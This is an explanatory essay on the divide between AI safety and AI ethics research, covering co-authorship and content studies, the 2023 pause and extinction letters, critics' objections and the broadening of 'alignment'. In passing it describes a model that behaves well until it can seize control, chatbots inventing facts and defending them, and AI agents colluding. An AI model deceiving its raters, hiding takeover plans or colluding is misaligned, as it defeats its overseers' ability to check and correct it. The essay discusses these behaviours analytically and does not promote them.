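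The 83.1% figure is less informative than it looks, because some homophily is built into the labels. Co-authors share their paper's keywords, which help decide each author's field, and shuffling the labels does not correct for this. Roytburg and Miller describe the figure as collaboration between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, but that can't be right. By their definition, a pure safety author could never have co-written a paper with a pure ethics author, because it would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. They must have sorted people more loosely to count links between the fields, perhaps by the field each leaned towards. Their table also shows that 51% of authors with two or more papers were mixed.

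The keywords also misclassify many papers. In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, they identified 91% of the safety papers and 80% of the ethics papers, but false-positive rates were 41% for safety and 56% for ethics. The language model filtered out many of the irrelevant papers, but it did not replace the keyword score. Because the safety keywords include "explainability", "testing" and "validation", a paper on explaining loan refusals to applicants could easily be scored as partly safety research.

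Roytburg and Miller write in their abstract that just 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. Their results instead show that the best-connected 5% of *authors* lie on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors linking safety researchers to ethics researchers. With the field labels shuffled at random, the figure is 86.4%. Almost all of this concentration would therefore exist even if the labels meant nothing, because a few prolific people hold most co-authorship networks together. The finding gives little support to the idea that cooperation between safety and ethics is unusually fragile.

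They also counted how many pairs of researchers were connected by a chain of five links or fewer. These chains connected 16.9% of pairs with one person in each field, below the 21.5% expected if the labels were random. But they connected only 15.0% of pairs in which both people worked on ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers were slightly further from one another than from safety researchers.

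The study shows that people tend to co-write papers with others who use similar vocabulary, which would probably be true of any two specialisms. Roytburg and Miller note that co-authorship measures active collaboration and misses other kinds of influence. It also doesn't measure goodwill. Two researchers might read each other's work, sign the same letter and advise the same senator without writing a paper together, and others might write one together only because they have the same employer.

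### Who engages with the other field's ideas

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied the content of every paper from the two main AI ethics conferences since 2018, and of a similar number of safety papers from their earlier review and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. They had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, score each paper from 1 to 4 on two measures. **Engagement** is how directly a paper addresses the other field's positions, and **integration** is how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Scores of 3 or 4 count as high, so there are four possible modes, depending on whether a paper scores high or low on each measure.

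| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers | Papers in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | low | low | 96.0% | 94.8% | 3,373 |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | low | high | 1.4% | 2.7% | 72 |
| Critical bridging | high | high | 1.2% | 2.1% | 59 |
| Radical confrontation | high | low | 1.5% | 0.3% | 32 |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers whose full text was available. In coexistence, authors present both sets of concerns together without discussing where they conflict. In bridging, they address the disagreements and try to build something that serves both fields. In confrontation, they reject the other side's way of seeing the problem, for instance by arguing that fears about loss of control assume AI works much better than it does.

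The 95.4% figure doesn't measure hostility. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to discuss the tension between the fields, but the scores can't be used to tell whether an omission was deliberate. Someone who writes about mislabelled images and never mentions ethics is doing what specialists normally do. Nobody can say whether 95.4% is high without similar figures for other neighbouring fields. A smaller share of papers never refer to the other field at all, 75% in ethics and 60% in safety.

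Ethics papers were more than four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, and safety papers were more likely to fall under coexistence or bridging. This fits the history of the proposals, since people concerned about existential risk made several of the early offers. The two collections are not quite comparable, however, because the ethics collection contains everything that two conferences published, while the safety collection consists partly of papers chosen from particular laboratories and authors.

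The scores are also rather uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves and compared the results with the model's using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

*κ* = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The people checking the model's scores began with modest values of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's reasons wherever they had disagreed with it, changed their own scores if the reasons persuaded them, and reached 0.68 and 0.62. The later values are not an independent check, because the checkers had seen the model's answers.

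Their sampling also made false bridges easier to find than missed ones. The sample included all 172 papers that the model had first put in one of the three rarer modes, but only 100 of the roughly 3,360 others. Each paper wrongly called disengaged among those 100 would represent about 34 in the whole collection, so two such errors would imply more missed papers than the 59 bridging papers they found. Most papers would still be disengaged, but the exact split of the 163 rarer papers deserves little weight.

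### What the bridging papers are about

The two fields engage with each other most often over **value alignment**, the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. Moral reasoning comes up in about 31% of both bridging and confrontation papers. Methods for learning what people want come up in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontation papers. Each subject comes up in about a tenth of disengaged papers. Bridging authors tend to apply a safety method to an ethical question, such as whose values a chatbot should follow. Confrontational authors often doubt that anyone can combine conflicting values into a single target. None of the bridging papers concerned a model's resistance to attack, although a fifth of the disengaged papers did.

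Bridging papers, which did most to join the fields, raised catastrophe as often as confrontation papers and more often than coexistence papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used another model, GPT-6.1 Sol, to group the arguments in the 163 papers into 15 themes. One theme, anticipating catastrophe while disputing how to describe it, appeared in 44% of bridging papers, 44% of confrontation papers and 21% of coexistence papers. Nobody checked these themes against an independent human reading, and the groups are small.

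A smaller pattern bears on the charge that people use AI ethics for its standing. Papers in all three of the rarer modes were more likely than disengaged papers to mention discrimination as a risk (42% to 50%, against 35%), but less likely to contribute methods for measuring or reducing unfairness (18% to 25%, against 30%). People who write about the relationship between the fields thus seem readier to cite discrimination than to work on it. This is weak evidence at most, because the differences were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and the pattern includes the confrontational papers, most of which came from ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do warn, however, that some people may invoke the other side's concerns as "rhetorical cover" without changing their own priorities.

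The study's best case for cooperation lies in particular problems that both fields already study from different directions:

- When the data changes after training, safety researchers ask whether a model still performs well and ethics researchers ask whether it is still fair.
- Both fields doubt that current tests measure what their designers say they measure. About three quarters of the 163 papers from each field touched on this.
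- With models that anyone can download, safety researchers worry about misuse, while ethics researchers ask who is accountable and who can afford access.
- Several AI agents that are each safe alone may fail together, either because they collude or because they share a component. Only six of the 163 papers discussed this.

Some of the problems the two fields share are conflicts, in which a measure adopted for one purpose can damage another. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite evidence that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups, and a proof that making a model both private and robust is harder than achieving either alone. The shared-remedy version of the continuum argument omits these conflicts, which give the two fields a practical reason to talk to each other even if they never agree about extinction.

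### The case for staying apart

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend joint work on problems but deliberately do not recommend merging the communities or their philosophies. Separate groups can follow separate lines of inquiry, and a forced synthesis might weaken both. Even confrontation can help by exposing whose evidence counts and how money affects which questions people ask. Disengagement lets researchers continue their work and may protect their funding from political quarrels, but each side keeps its caricature of the other, and problems that lie between the fields go unstudied.

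Another danger is that researchers in the stronger field will decide what the joint project is. Roytburg and Miller propose a shared benchmark that a model would pass only if it resisted attempts to bypass its safeguards and also treated groups fairly. This would be useful for a product that ought to exist, but for someone who thinks the police should not have facial recognition at all, certifying the system as robust and fair would make things worse. Roytburg and Miller call the two perspectives "profoundly complementary", which is true of many technical questions but much less true of whether the police should have facial recognition.

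Neither study shows why the fields are separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that private funding, lobbying and geopolitics may be the main causes of confrontation, but they did not measure any of these. If these are the main causes, a joint research agenda would not address them.

The clearest institutional attempt to bring the fields together is a professional body, the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh count it among the signs that bridging has begun. Roytburg and Miller, who addressed their paper to its members, welcomed the association but pointed out that its call for papers still put safety and ethics in separate tracks. They want mixed panels to review submissions, and workshops that require technical researchers and social scientists to write together. Without such measures, the association could host both groups and still produce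 what Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call compartmentalised coexistence.

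## 2023: the extinction letters and the objections of AI ethics scholars

Before 2023, the safety and ethics communities mostly argued in journals, at conferences and on web forums. OpenAI gave them a mass audience by releasing ChatGPT in late 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. That spring, people who feared extinction published two texts, one in March and one in May, and collected signatures from famous people for each. The March text covered both present harms and loss of control, while the May text left out present harms.

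### The pause letter and the one-sentence statement

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The main text never uses the word "extinction", but it comes much closer to the idea than the institute's 2015 letter did. In four consecutive questions, it asks whether people should let machines spread propaganda, automate all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace humans, and risk losing control of civilisation. The wording does not separate propaganda, which was already a problem, from loss of control, which was a forecast.

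The remedies are just as mixed. The letter proposes watermarks for synthetic media and liability for harm, along with tracking of large computing systems and public funding for technical safety research. Discrimination is missing, as it was in 2015. The letter lists eight qualities that AI systems should have, including "aligned" and "loyal" but not "fair".

By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures. Its prominent signatories include people long worried about extinction, such as Jaan Tallinn and MIRI's Nate Soares, and people from outside that camp, such as the economist Daron Acemoglu and the robot ethicist Alan Winfield. The signatures don't show which of the four questions persuaded each person.

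The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published its statement on 30 May. The 22-word statement says that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, and likens the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) counted more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) pointed out that a preamble mentioned other serious risks from AI. The sentence that people signed, however, names no present harm and makes no specific demand. It compares extinction risk to dangers that already had treaties and government departments, whereas in 2015 the familiar topic presented alongside extinction risk had been self-driving cars.

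AI ethics scholars objected to both texts. They raised four separate objections, often together, about whose work the campaigners used, who profits, what the campaigners believe, and whether the campaigns draw attention away from present harms.

### Co-optation: a footnote and its authors

The pause letter opens with the claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" can pose profound risks. A footnote cites 12 works in support, listed alphabetically, beginning with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. That paper criticised large language models for their biases and environmental impact. Its title compares such a model to a parrot because, in the authors' view, it strings together plausible words without understanding them.

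The four authors answered on 31 March in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which Gebru founded. They said that AI's harms are "real and present" and come from the people and corporations that deploy it. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* quoted their list of harms: exploited workers and stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and power concentrated in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they said they had proposed measures such as watermarking in 2021, but thought "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed the letter's recommendations.

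Max Tegmark, the institute's president, defended the footnote in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. He said a citation "just means we claim they're endorsing that sentence", not the whole letter. That rule is reasonable, but the footnote breaks it, because the authors' statement rejects the phrase "human-competitive intelligence", which describes the systems in the footnoted sentence.

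Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work appears in the same footnote, objected for a similar reason. She had co-written a 2022 paper arguing that present AI could already influence decisions about climate change, nuclear war and other existential threats, an argument close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis. She told Reuters that AI "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to make those threats worse. *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* (2023) likewise described misinformation, effects on jobs and safety as real risks, "but not in the way the letter implies".

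The co-optation charge is that extinction campaigners borrow the standing of AI ethics without adopting its aims or sharing power. The footnote is good evidence of borrowed standing. The letter adopted some of the field's aims, such as auditing and liability, but not others, such as ending exploitative labour. Sharing power would have meant at least asking the four authors before citing them, and their reaction suggests that nobody did. The footnote also failed to win credibility, since Reuters, PC Gamer and Fox Business all ran headlines about researchers rejecting a letter that cited them.

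The May statement had no footnotes, so no one could object to being cited in it. Critics objected instead to what it left out. Mark Riedl, an AI researcher, said that a focus on existential threats implies that other harms "are not happening or are not of consequence". Campaigners therefore risk being accused of co-optation if they mention present harms and of distraction if they don't. They could probably avoid both accusations by drafting a text with ethics researchers, but the two groups would have to agree on what to demand.

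### Company self-interest

Joanna Bryson, who studies AI policy, called the May statement "openly regulatory interference" and suspected that its purpose was to slow or misdirect the European Union's AI Act. *Nature* argued in a June 2023 editorial that the idea of an all-powerful machine attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. In their Scientific American essay *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender called the companies' 2023 safety promises to President Biden "toothless" and accused corporate laboratories of producing pseudoscientific reports that send regulators after imaginary scenarios. In 2025 they published *The AI Con*, a book against AI hype.

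The company heads' choice of which letter to sign gives the charge some support. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that Altman had criticised the March letter, which would have obliged OpenAI to stop training, for lacking "technical nuance about where we need the pause". Two months later he signed a statement that required nothing of OpenAI. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* argued that if industry leaders really believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. The leaders might reply that a less careful rival would carry on, but a company can use that reply to excuse almost anything.

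Hanna and Bender are also right that extinction campaigners relied on company research. The March letter cites a Microsoft paper on GPT-4 and OpenAI's technical report as evidence that AI was becoming "human-competitive". Hanna and Bender list both as junk science, partly because OpenAI would not describe its training data, so outsiders could not check whether a test question was new to the model. That complaint about secrecy is still valid, but their claim that language models cannot reason now looks wrong.

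Brauner and Chan replied that most signatories of the May statement were academics who did not work for industry. This answers the suggestion that the whole statement was an industry ploy, but a company can still benefit from a sincere professor's signature. The March letter raised a different conflict of interest. Elon Musk's foundation had given the Future of Life Institute about €3.5 million in 2021, and Musk launched a rival to OpenAI a few months after signing the letter. Tegmark said that Musk had no part in drafting it.

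Technology executives also argued that talk of extinction risk distracts from present harms. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, is one of the fullest statements of this distraction charge, and Blaise Agüera y Arcas is a vice president at Google. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, warned in November 2023 that speculation about the future could crowd out nearer challenges. If a company's interest in a conclusion were enough to discredit it, the distraction charge would be discredited too.

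AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decisions, restated the self-interest objection in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025). Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that a company loses nothing by worrying about extinction, because either AI stays controllable and profits continue, or it doesn't and profits no longer matter. They leave out what governments might do in the meantime. A pause or a strict liability law would cost a company money whether or not its AI ever escaped control. The objection is therefore much stronger against a warning without demands, like the May statement, than against the March letter. Critics who accuse companies of safety-washing, or presenting commercial work as safety work, need to examine the companies' actions as well as the statements they signed.

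### Ideology and the word "TESCREAL"

Bender, Gebru and their Stochastic Parrots co-authors also objected to the beliefs behind the March letter. In a passage that Axbom (2023) quoted, they called the Future of Life Institute a "longtermist organization", aligned with a vision in which people become enhanced posthumans, colonise space and create trillions of digital people. Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call the wider outlook TESCREAL, after seven movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They trace it to eugenics, and Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter* reported that other critics made the same link. On this view, people who promise a paradise through AI belong to the same movement as those who warn of an apocalypse.

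Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues argue in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* that the forums, career advice and prize competitions through which the AI safety community grew also reinforce its beliefs. If so, agreement among its members is weaker evidence for those beliefs than it seems, because many of them learned the subject from one another.

The longtermist argument is partly arithmetic. Suppose a project has one chance in a billion of preventing extinction, and 100 trillion people will be born if humanity survives. Its expected benefit is

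10⁻⁹ × 10¹⁴ = 100,000 lives

so it beats a hospital that is certain to save 10,000. Loi and colleagues make several objections to this kind of calculation. The probability is only somebody's opinion, unlike the measured frequency of heads in coin tosses. A person's rights are not a quantity that a large enough benefit elsewhere can outweigh. The method also tends to overlook dangers with long causal chains, such as rights violations that erode democracy until governments can no longer cooperate against any existential threat. They conclude that real dialogue is impossible while longtermists reason this way, because "one framework is designed to override the other".

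That is a serious objection to longtermism, but people can fear extinction without being longtermists. A 1% chance of killing all of the roughly eight billion people alive now means about 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Critics may still dispute the 1%. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously and accepts that future people matter, but it rejects general AI as the "sole focus" of policy and wants governments to concentrate on accountability for existing systems.

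Torres (2026) takes a harder position in *AI Safety, Explained*, arguing that the traditional aims of AI safety are themselves "pro-extinctionist". The piece was written after a publicised resignation from Anthropic had brought extinction risk back into the news. Torres starts from Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk, which includes anything that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, and takes that potential to mean a cosmic civilisation of digital posthumans. On this reading, never building superintelligence would count as an existential catastrophe, and an "aligned" system would be one that creates this civilisation.

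Torres is largely right about the history, since Bostrom and Yudkowsky hoped for a posthuman future and shaped the field. But many people now use the field's terms without sharing those hopes, and Yudkowsky himself called in March 2023 for a shutdown of advanced AI development. Torres partly allows for this by limiting the claim to AI safety "as traditionally conceived".

The ideology objection matters most to anyone planning a coalition, because two people who march for the same pause will disagree about when it should end if one wants to make superintelligence safe and the other wants it never to be built.

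### The risk and the politics of the risk

A campaigner's donors and philosophy may justify suspicion, but they aren't evidence of how likely extinction is. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, recommend evaluating a risk separately from the politics of discussing it. They borrow a grid from corporate risk management that plots likelihood against impact. They tentatively place runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact. They place discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact.

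People using the grid can address more than one risk. Sætra and Danaher compare the situation to that of a chemical company that could have a spill this year and whose carbon-intensive business may not survive in the long run. Competent executives would plan for both. They could also analyse a risk and decide to tolerate it, so a government could acknowledge the May statement without committing to large spending.

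The proposal may not satisfy the critics it most needs to win over. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that many critics think choosing which risks to put on the grid is already a political act. Bender has said that people focused on existential risk are "not natural allies" of those working on real harms, and called them "johnny-come-latelys" who overlook critics' earlier work. Sætra and Danaher see perhaps a slim chance of a truce on particular measures, such as audits, along the lines Stix and Maas had suggested.

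Others on the ethics side were more open to joint work. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, shared a June 2023 statement against AI harms that Gebru also signed. VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement* reported her view that both present harms and "uncertain hazards and risks on the horizon" needed urgent attention.

*Nature*'s editorial told readers in its headline to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday" and called existential-risk narratives fearmongering. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, answered that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A precaution that costs *C* and would prevent a loss *L* is worth taking if the probability of the loss is greater than *C* ÷ *L*, a threshold that falls as *L* grows.

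Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after managers overruled engineers who had warned about cold weather. NASA's managers had aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put the real risk at about 1 in 100. For AI, Price suggests a standard at least as strict as commercial aviation's, which is about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Critics usually object that such a rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a big enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities leading AI scientists give are far from tiny.

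Price signed the March letter and is a former academic director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he is not neutral. The principle is still sound, and *Nature*'s advice to stop talking violates it. But a risk can meet a low threshold for being taken seriously without being a high priority. Richards and colleagues think that some research on existential risk is worthwhile and deny only that it should be a global priority, and Price's argument does little to refute that position.

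### Distraction: the argument

Distraction is the oldest of the four objections and the only one that researchers have tested with much data. In May 2023, Mittelstadt and Wachter, of the Oxford Internet Institute, urged people to recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and to focus on today's problems. In a letter published by Free Press, a coalition complained that people harmed by AI remained marginal in official consultations because they discussed "real and present danger and not science fiction". In the coalition's experience, an association with science fiction had become an advantage, though Critch and Krueger had described it three years earlier as a handicap for extinction research.

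Richards and colleagues explain how a focus on extinction could distract from other risks. Governments pass only so many laws each year, academics can consider only so many risks, and people copy one another's choice of what to worry about. If extinction becomes a global priority, something else must become a lower one. Rules designed for one danger can also interfere with rules for another. Limits on publishing AI models, for instance, might prevent a system from spreading beyond human control but could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies.

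Brauner and Chan answered that present harms and extinction risk share causes. They cited the Dutch tax authority, which replaced human judgement with AI risk profiles in the name of efficiency and wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of fraud. They also pointed to climate policy, in which governments deal with today's air pollution and prepare for worse weather later. Their argument doesn't settle the factual question of whether politicians and editors actually treat present harms and extinction risk together.

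### Three experiments on public concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people. Study 1 had 3,000 participants in the United States, Study 2 had 1,500 each in the United States and Britain, and Study 3 had 4,800 in the United States.

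Hoes and Gilardi had one group of participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as an existential threat. A second group read about immediate risks such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers took real headlines and used ChatGPT to rewrite them all in the style of the New York Times, so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

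Reading the extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. If the distraction charge were right, ratings of immediate harms should have fallen at the same time. The table gives the change in those ratings among people who read the extinction headlines, with P-values adjusted for the number of tests. A small P-value means a change that large would be unlikely if the headlines had no effect.

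| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P < 0.01) | not asked | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Capability | 1 to 10 | not asked | not asked | +0.14 (P = 0.56) |
| Likelihood | 1 to 10 | not asked | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact | 1 to 10 | not asked | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

Six of the seven changes are increases, though only the one in Study 1 is statistically clear. The impact rating in Study 2 fell by 0.42 points, a change that just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Study 3 was larger and did not reproduce the fall, though it differed from Study 2 in having no British participants and asking everyone to rate every statement. Study 3's coefficients and unadjusted P-values imply that any average drop in the likelihood or impact ratings was probably no more than about 0.2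 points out of 10, which is fairly strong evidence against a large drop.

Participants in every group of Study 3 thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong forum post, concluded from the results that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more cautious in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

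That caution is justified, because a participant can rate both dangers highly, while newspapers have limited space and parliamentary committees have limited time. The first two studies also included a ranking task, which is closer to a forced choice, but Hoes and Gilardi based their verdict on the ratings. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news coverage. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on institutions' agendas, funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

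### Searches, followers and grants

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Members of Congress introduced bills that year on deepfakes, workers' rights and transparency. Catastrophic risks took up more of the agenda at the UK's Bletchley summit, which civil-society groups criticised. The organisers said existing national and international processes were better places to deal with problems like discrimination.

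Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" rose after the spring of 2023, but this may only reflect growing interest in AI generally. A regression on search data since January 2022 that controls for general interest in AI gives mixed results for 14 topics connected with present harms. When interest in existential risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for Emily Bender rose by 0.4 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, rose by 0.3. Searches for copyright fell by 0.3 and searches for AI ethics by 0.1. For the other ten topics, the effect was indistinguishable from zero.

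Those estimates are reliable only if nothing else drove both kinds of search. A lawsuit or a popular new product could easily have done so, and most people who search for "copyright" aren't thinking about AI. The increases are consistent with Twitter follower counts, which grew faster for prominent critics, including Bender and Meredith Whittaker, during and after the burst of extinction coverage. Journalists who want to report a quarrel need to quote both sides, so the extinction letters may have made their opponents better known.

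Funding for some ethics organisations also grew. In 2021, the Ford Foundation promised the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it promised $1.33 million over three years, an increase from about $110,000 to $440,000 a year. Its support for DAIR went from $1 million over three years to $1.1 million over two. In November, ten American foundations announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Funding therefore did not collapse immediately after the letters appeared, but foundations often take months to approve a grant, and they may have started considering some of these grants before then.

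The climate comparison is less helpful than it seems. Rich countries mostly brought air pollution under control before they turned to climate change, and poor countries never stopped caring about pollution, so climate change may not have distracted anyone. But air pollution still contributes to about a tenth of deaths worldwide, and nobody knows how many fewer people would die from it if climate campaigners had worked on it instead.

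*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reviewed the evidence on the distraction charge and judged it "largely unsupported". That seems right for public concern and interest. But the charge also concerns editors, funders and legislators, and there is much less evidence about them. Searches and follower counts show what readers looked for, but reveal little about which stories an editor dropped. The grants show that some foundations gave more, but other applicants may have lost out.

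As some evidence on the other side, Loi and colleagues report that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research, vastly more than Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League and DAIR. The sum shows how unequal the two fields' resources are, but the money was a distraction only if it would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Open Philanthropy was already concerned about advanced AI in 2015.

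Their example from the US Senate is more relevant to how legislators spend their time. In 2022 an Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a technology adviser, Max Katz, with Senator Martin Heinrich, who then became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy. A well-placed adviser can influence which subjects senators consider without changing what the public worries about. Measuring that influence would require comparing how much time senators and their staff spent on discrimination, fraud and extinction before and after 2023.

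## What companies called safety, and the charge of safety-washing

The company heads who signed the May 2023 statement on extinction also employed people to work on "AI safety" or "AI alignment". Much of that work was getting chatbots to follow instructions and refuse offensive or illegal requests. Some people who feared extinction thought that using the same name for this work would damage their cause. Others suspected companies of using the name to present ordinary product development as protection.

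### How "safety" and "alignment" widened

"AI safety" had covered self-driving cars as well as extinction since about 2015, so people who wanted a word for the original problem turned to "alignment". In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger recalls that his 2021 PhD thesis called "alignment" "more specific to x-safety", meaning safety from existential risk.

The word "alignment" was never very specific, and none of the following definitions mentions extinction. In a forum discussion, *The goal of alignment is that the AI does not kill everyone*, Paul Christiano traced the word to the computer scientist Stuart Russell's "value alignment", which meant matching an AI's goals to the values of the human race. MIRI then defined an aligned system as one that "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano called his own subject "AI control" until 2017, when he switched to "alignment" at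 MIRI's suggestion. He used it to mean building systems that try to do what their operators want. Yudkowsky used it for everything that would make advanced AI turn out well, which Christiano considered "an absolutely terrible definition" because almost anything could count.

Companies took up the word because of GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT. Krueger explains in the sequel, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, that GPT-3 only continued text and did not follow instructions. To get the French for "apple", a user had to type the start of a list of fruit with French translations for the model to continue. Alignment techniques turned the model into a product anyone could use. Problems that Krueger and others had long worried about, and that most AI researchers had dismissed, quickly became central to the field.

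The same techniques can serve several purposes. In one common technique, human raters compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains the model to produce more of the kind they prefer. If the raters mark down slurs, the model becomes less offensive. If they mark down stereotypes, it may become less biased, and a developer might hope that marking down deception makes a takeover less likely. A company can therefore call all of this alignment with some justification. But while raters can spot a slur by reading an answer, they might miss a model that planned to seize control later, because it might give perfect answers until then. Krueger calls the problem of finding out whether alignment has worked the "assurance problem", and thinks it could be much harder than alignment itself.

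Companies probably gained most from the wide meaning of "safety", since the training that made a chatbot easier to sell also counted as safety work. Alignment researchers gained a subject that their colleagues took seriously. People worried about discrimination also gained, because racial and gender bias were among the main targets of early safety work on language models. People who wanted a word for preventing extinction lost out. In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?* (2022), the MIRI researcher Soares complained that "alignment" was sliding down the "semantic treadmill" and that he might soon need a new term.

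### Christiano's objection

Christiano, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, argued against the wide meaning in *AI alignment is distinct from its near-term applications* (Christiano, 2022), about two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. There he put the risk of an irreversible catastrophe such as extinction at 10–20%. He also thought existing chatbots were misaligned in a milder way. ChatGPT, for instance, often made up facts and defended them when challenged. He accepted the continuum argument as a guide to research, and wanted researchers to practise on such faults, especially dishonesty, before AI became too clever for people to check its claims.

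Companies were using alignment to produce "extremely conservative and inoffensive systems". Christiano worried that if they presented these as alignment's great successes, people who found the chatbots irritating might turn against alignment as a whole, including the effort to stop AI from killing everyone. He therefore distinguished the ability to control a model's behavior from the choice of how it should behave. Alignment would let a developer decide whether its model wrote sexual content or commented on politics, and as an alignment researcher he took no side on those decisions. He wanted to press developers on only one decision, which was not to deploy a system with a significant risk of killing everyone.

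The replies to his post show early signs of the backlash. One reader described how Stability AI had retrained its image generator, Stable Diffusion 2.0, on data without sexual images, and how annoyed users then began to train their own models. Another asked whether anybody still cared about existential risk or only about making sure ChatGPT didn't oppose abortion. A commenter on *Public-facing censorship is safety theater*, a post from that September, had already warned that conservatives and libertarians would take AI safety for left-wing censorship, as many later did.

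Christiano's separation works less well for people who object to who controls the AI. One commenter pointed out that if a few companies built all the leading models, alignment could give them unprecedented influence over culture, so anger at alignment might not be a misunderstanding. Christiano answered that such people should oppose particular uses of AI, or its development, rather than hope that nobody can control it. That is a good reason to want controllable AI, but it doesn't answer the commenter's complaint about concentrated power. Casper, in *Existential AI safety is not separate from near term*, agreed with Christiano about the backlash but rejected the general idea that work on existential safety is separate from work on present systems.

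### A name for extinction alone

Some people who feared extinction also tried to avoid the confusion by using a name that nobody could broaden. They called their own position "AI notkilleveryoneism", though it sounds like a critic's joke. A post that MIRI (2023) published that March refers to "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment)". Christiano found the proposed name amusing and was sympathetic to it, but he usually just talked about building an AI "that won't deliberately kill us".

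*Response to nostalgebraist* defends the name as outreach, on the grounds that ordinary people don't want to be murdered by AI, whatever they think about the distant future. This is nearly the opposite of the continuum argument, because it starts with everyone's death and doesn't address present harms such as being refused a loan. Using the name also commits people to the strong claim that AI would kill everyone. One commenter thought an AI takeover would probably not kill literally everyone, but still saw a substantial chance of a billion deaths.

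The name never caught on widely. "Existential safety", which Critch and Krueger had used in the title of their 2020 research agenda, made the same distinction more soberly. When Krueger became a research director at the British government's AI Safety Institute, his fellow director Yarin Gal said he was an AI safety researcher but not an existential safety researcher. Krueger cites this as a sign that the broad term "AI safety" had partly succeeded, because it had made room for a senior colleague who did not identify with the narrower cause.

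### Two accusations with the same name

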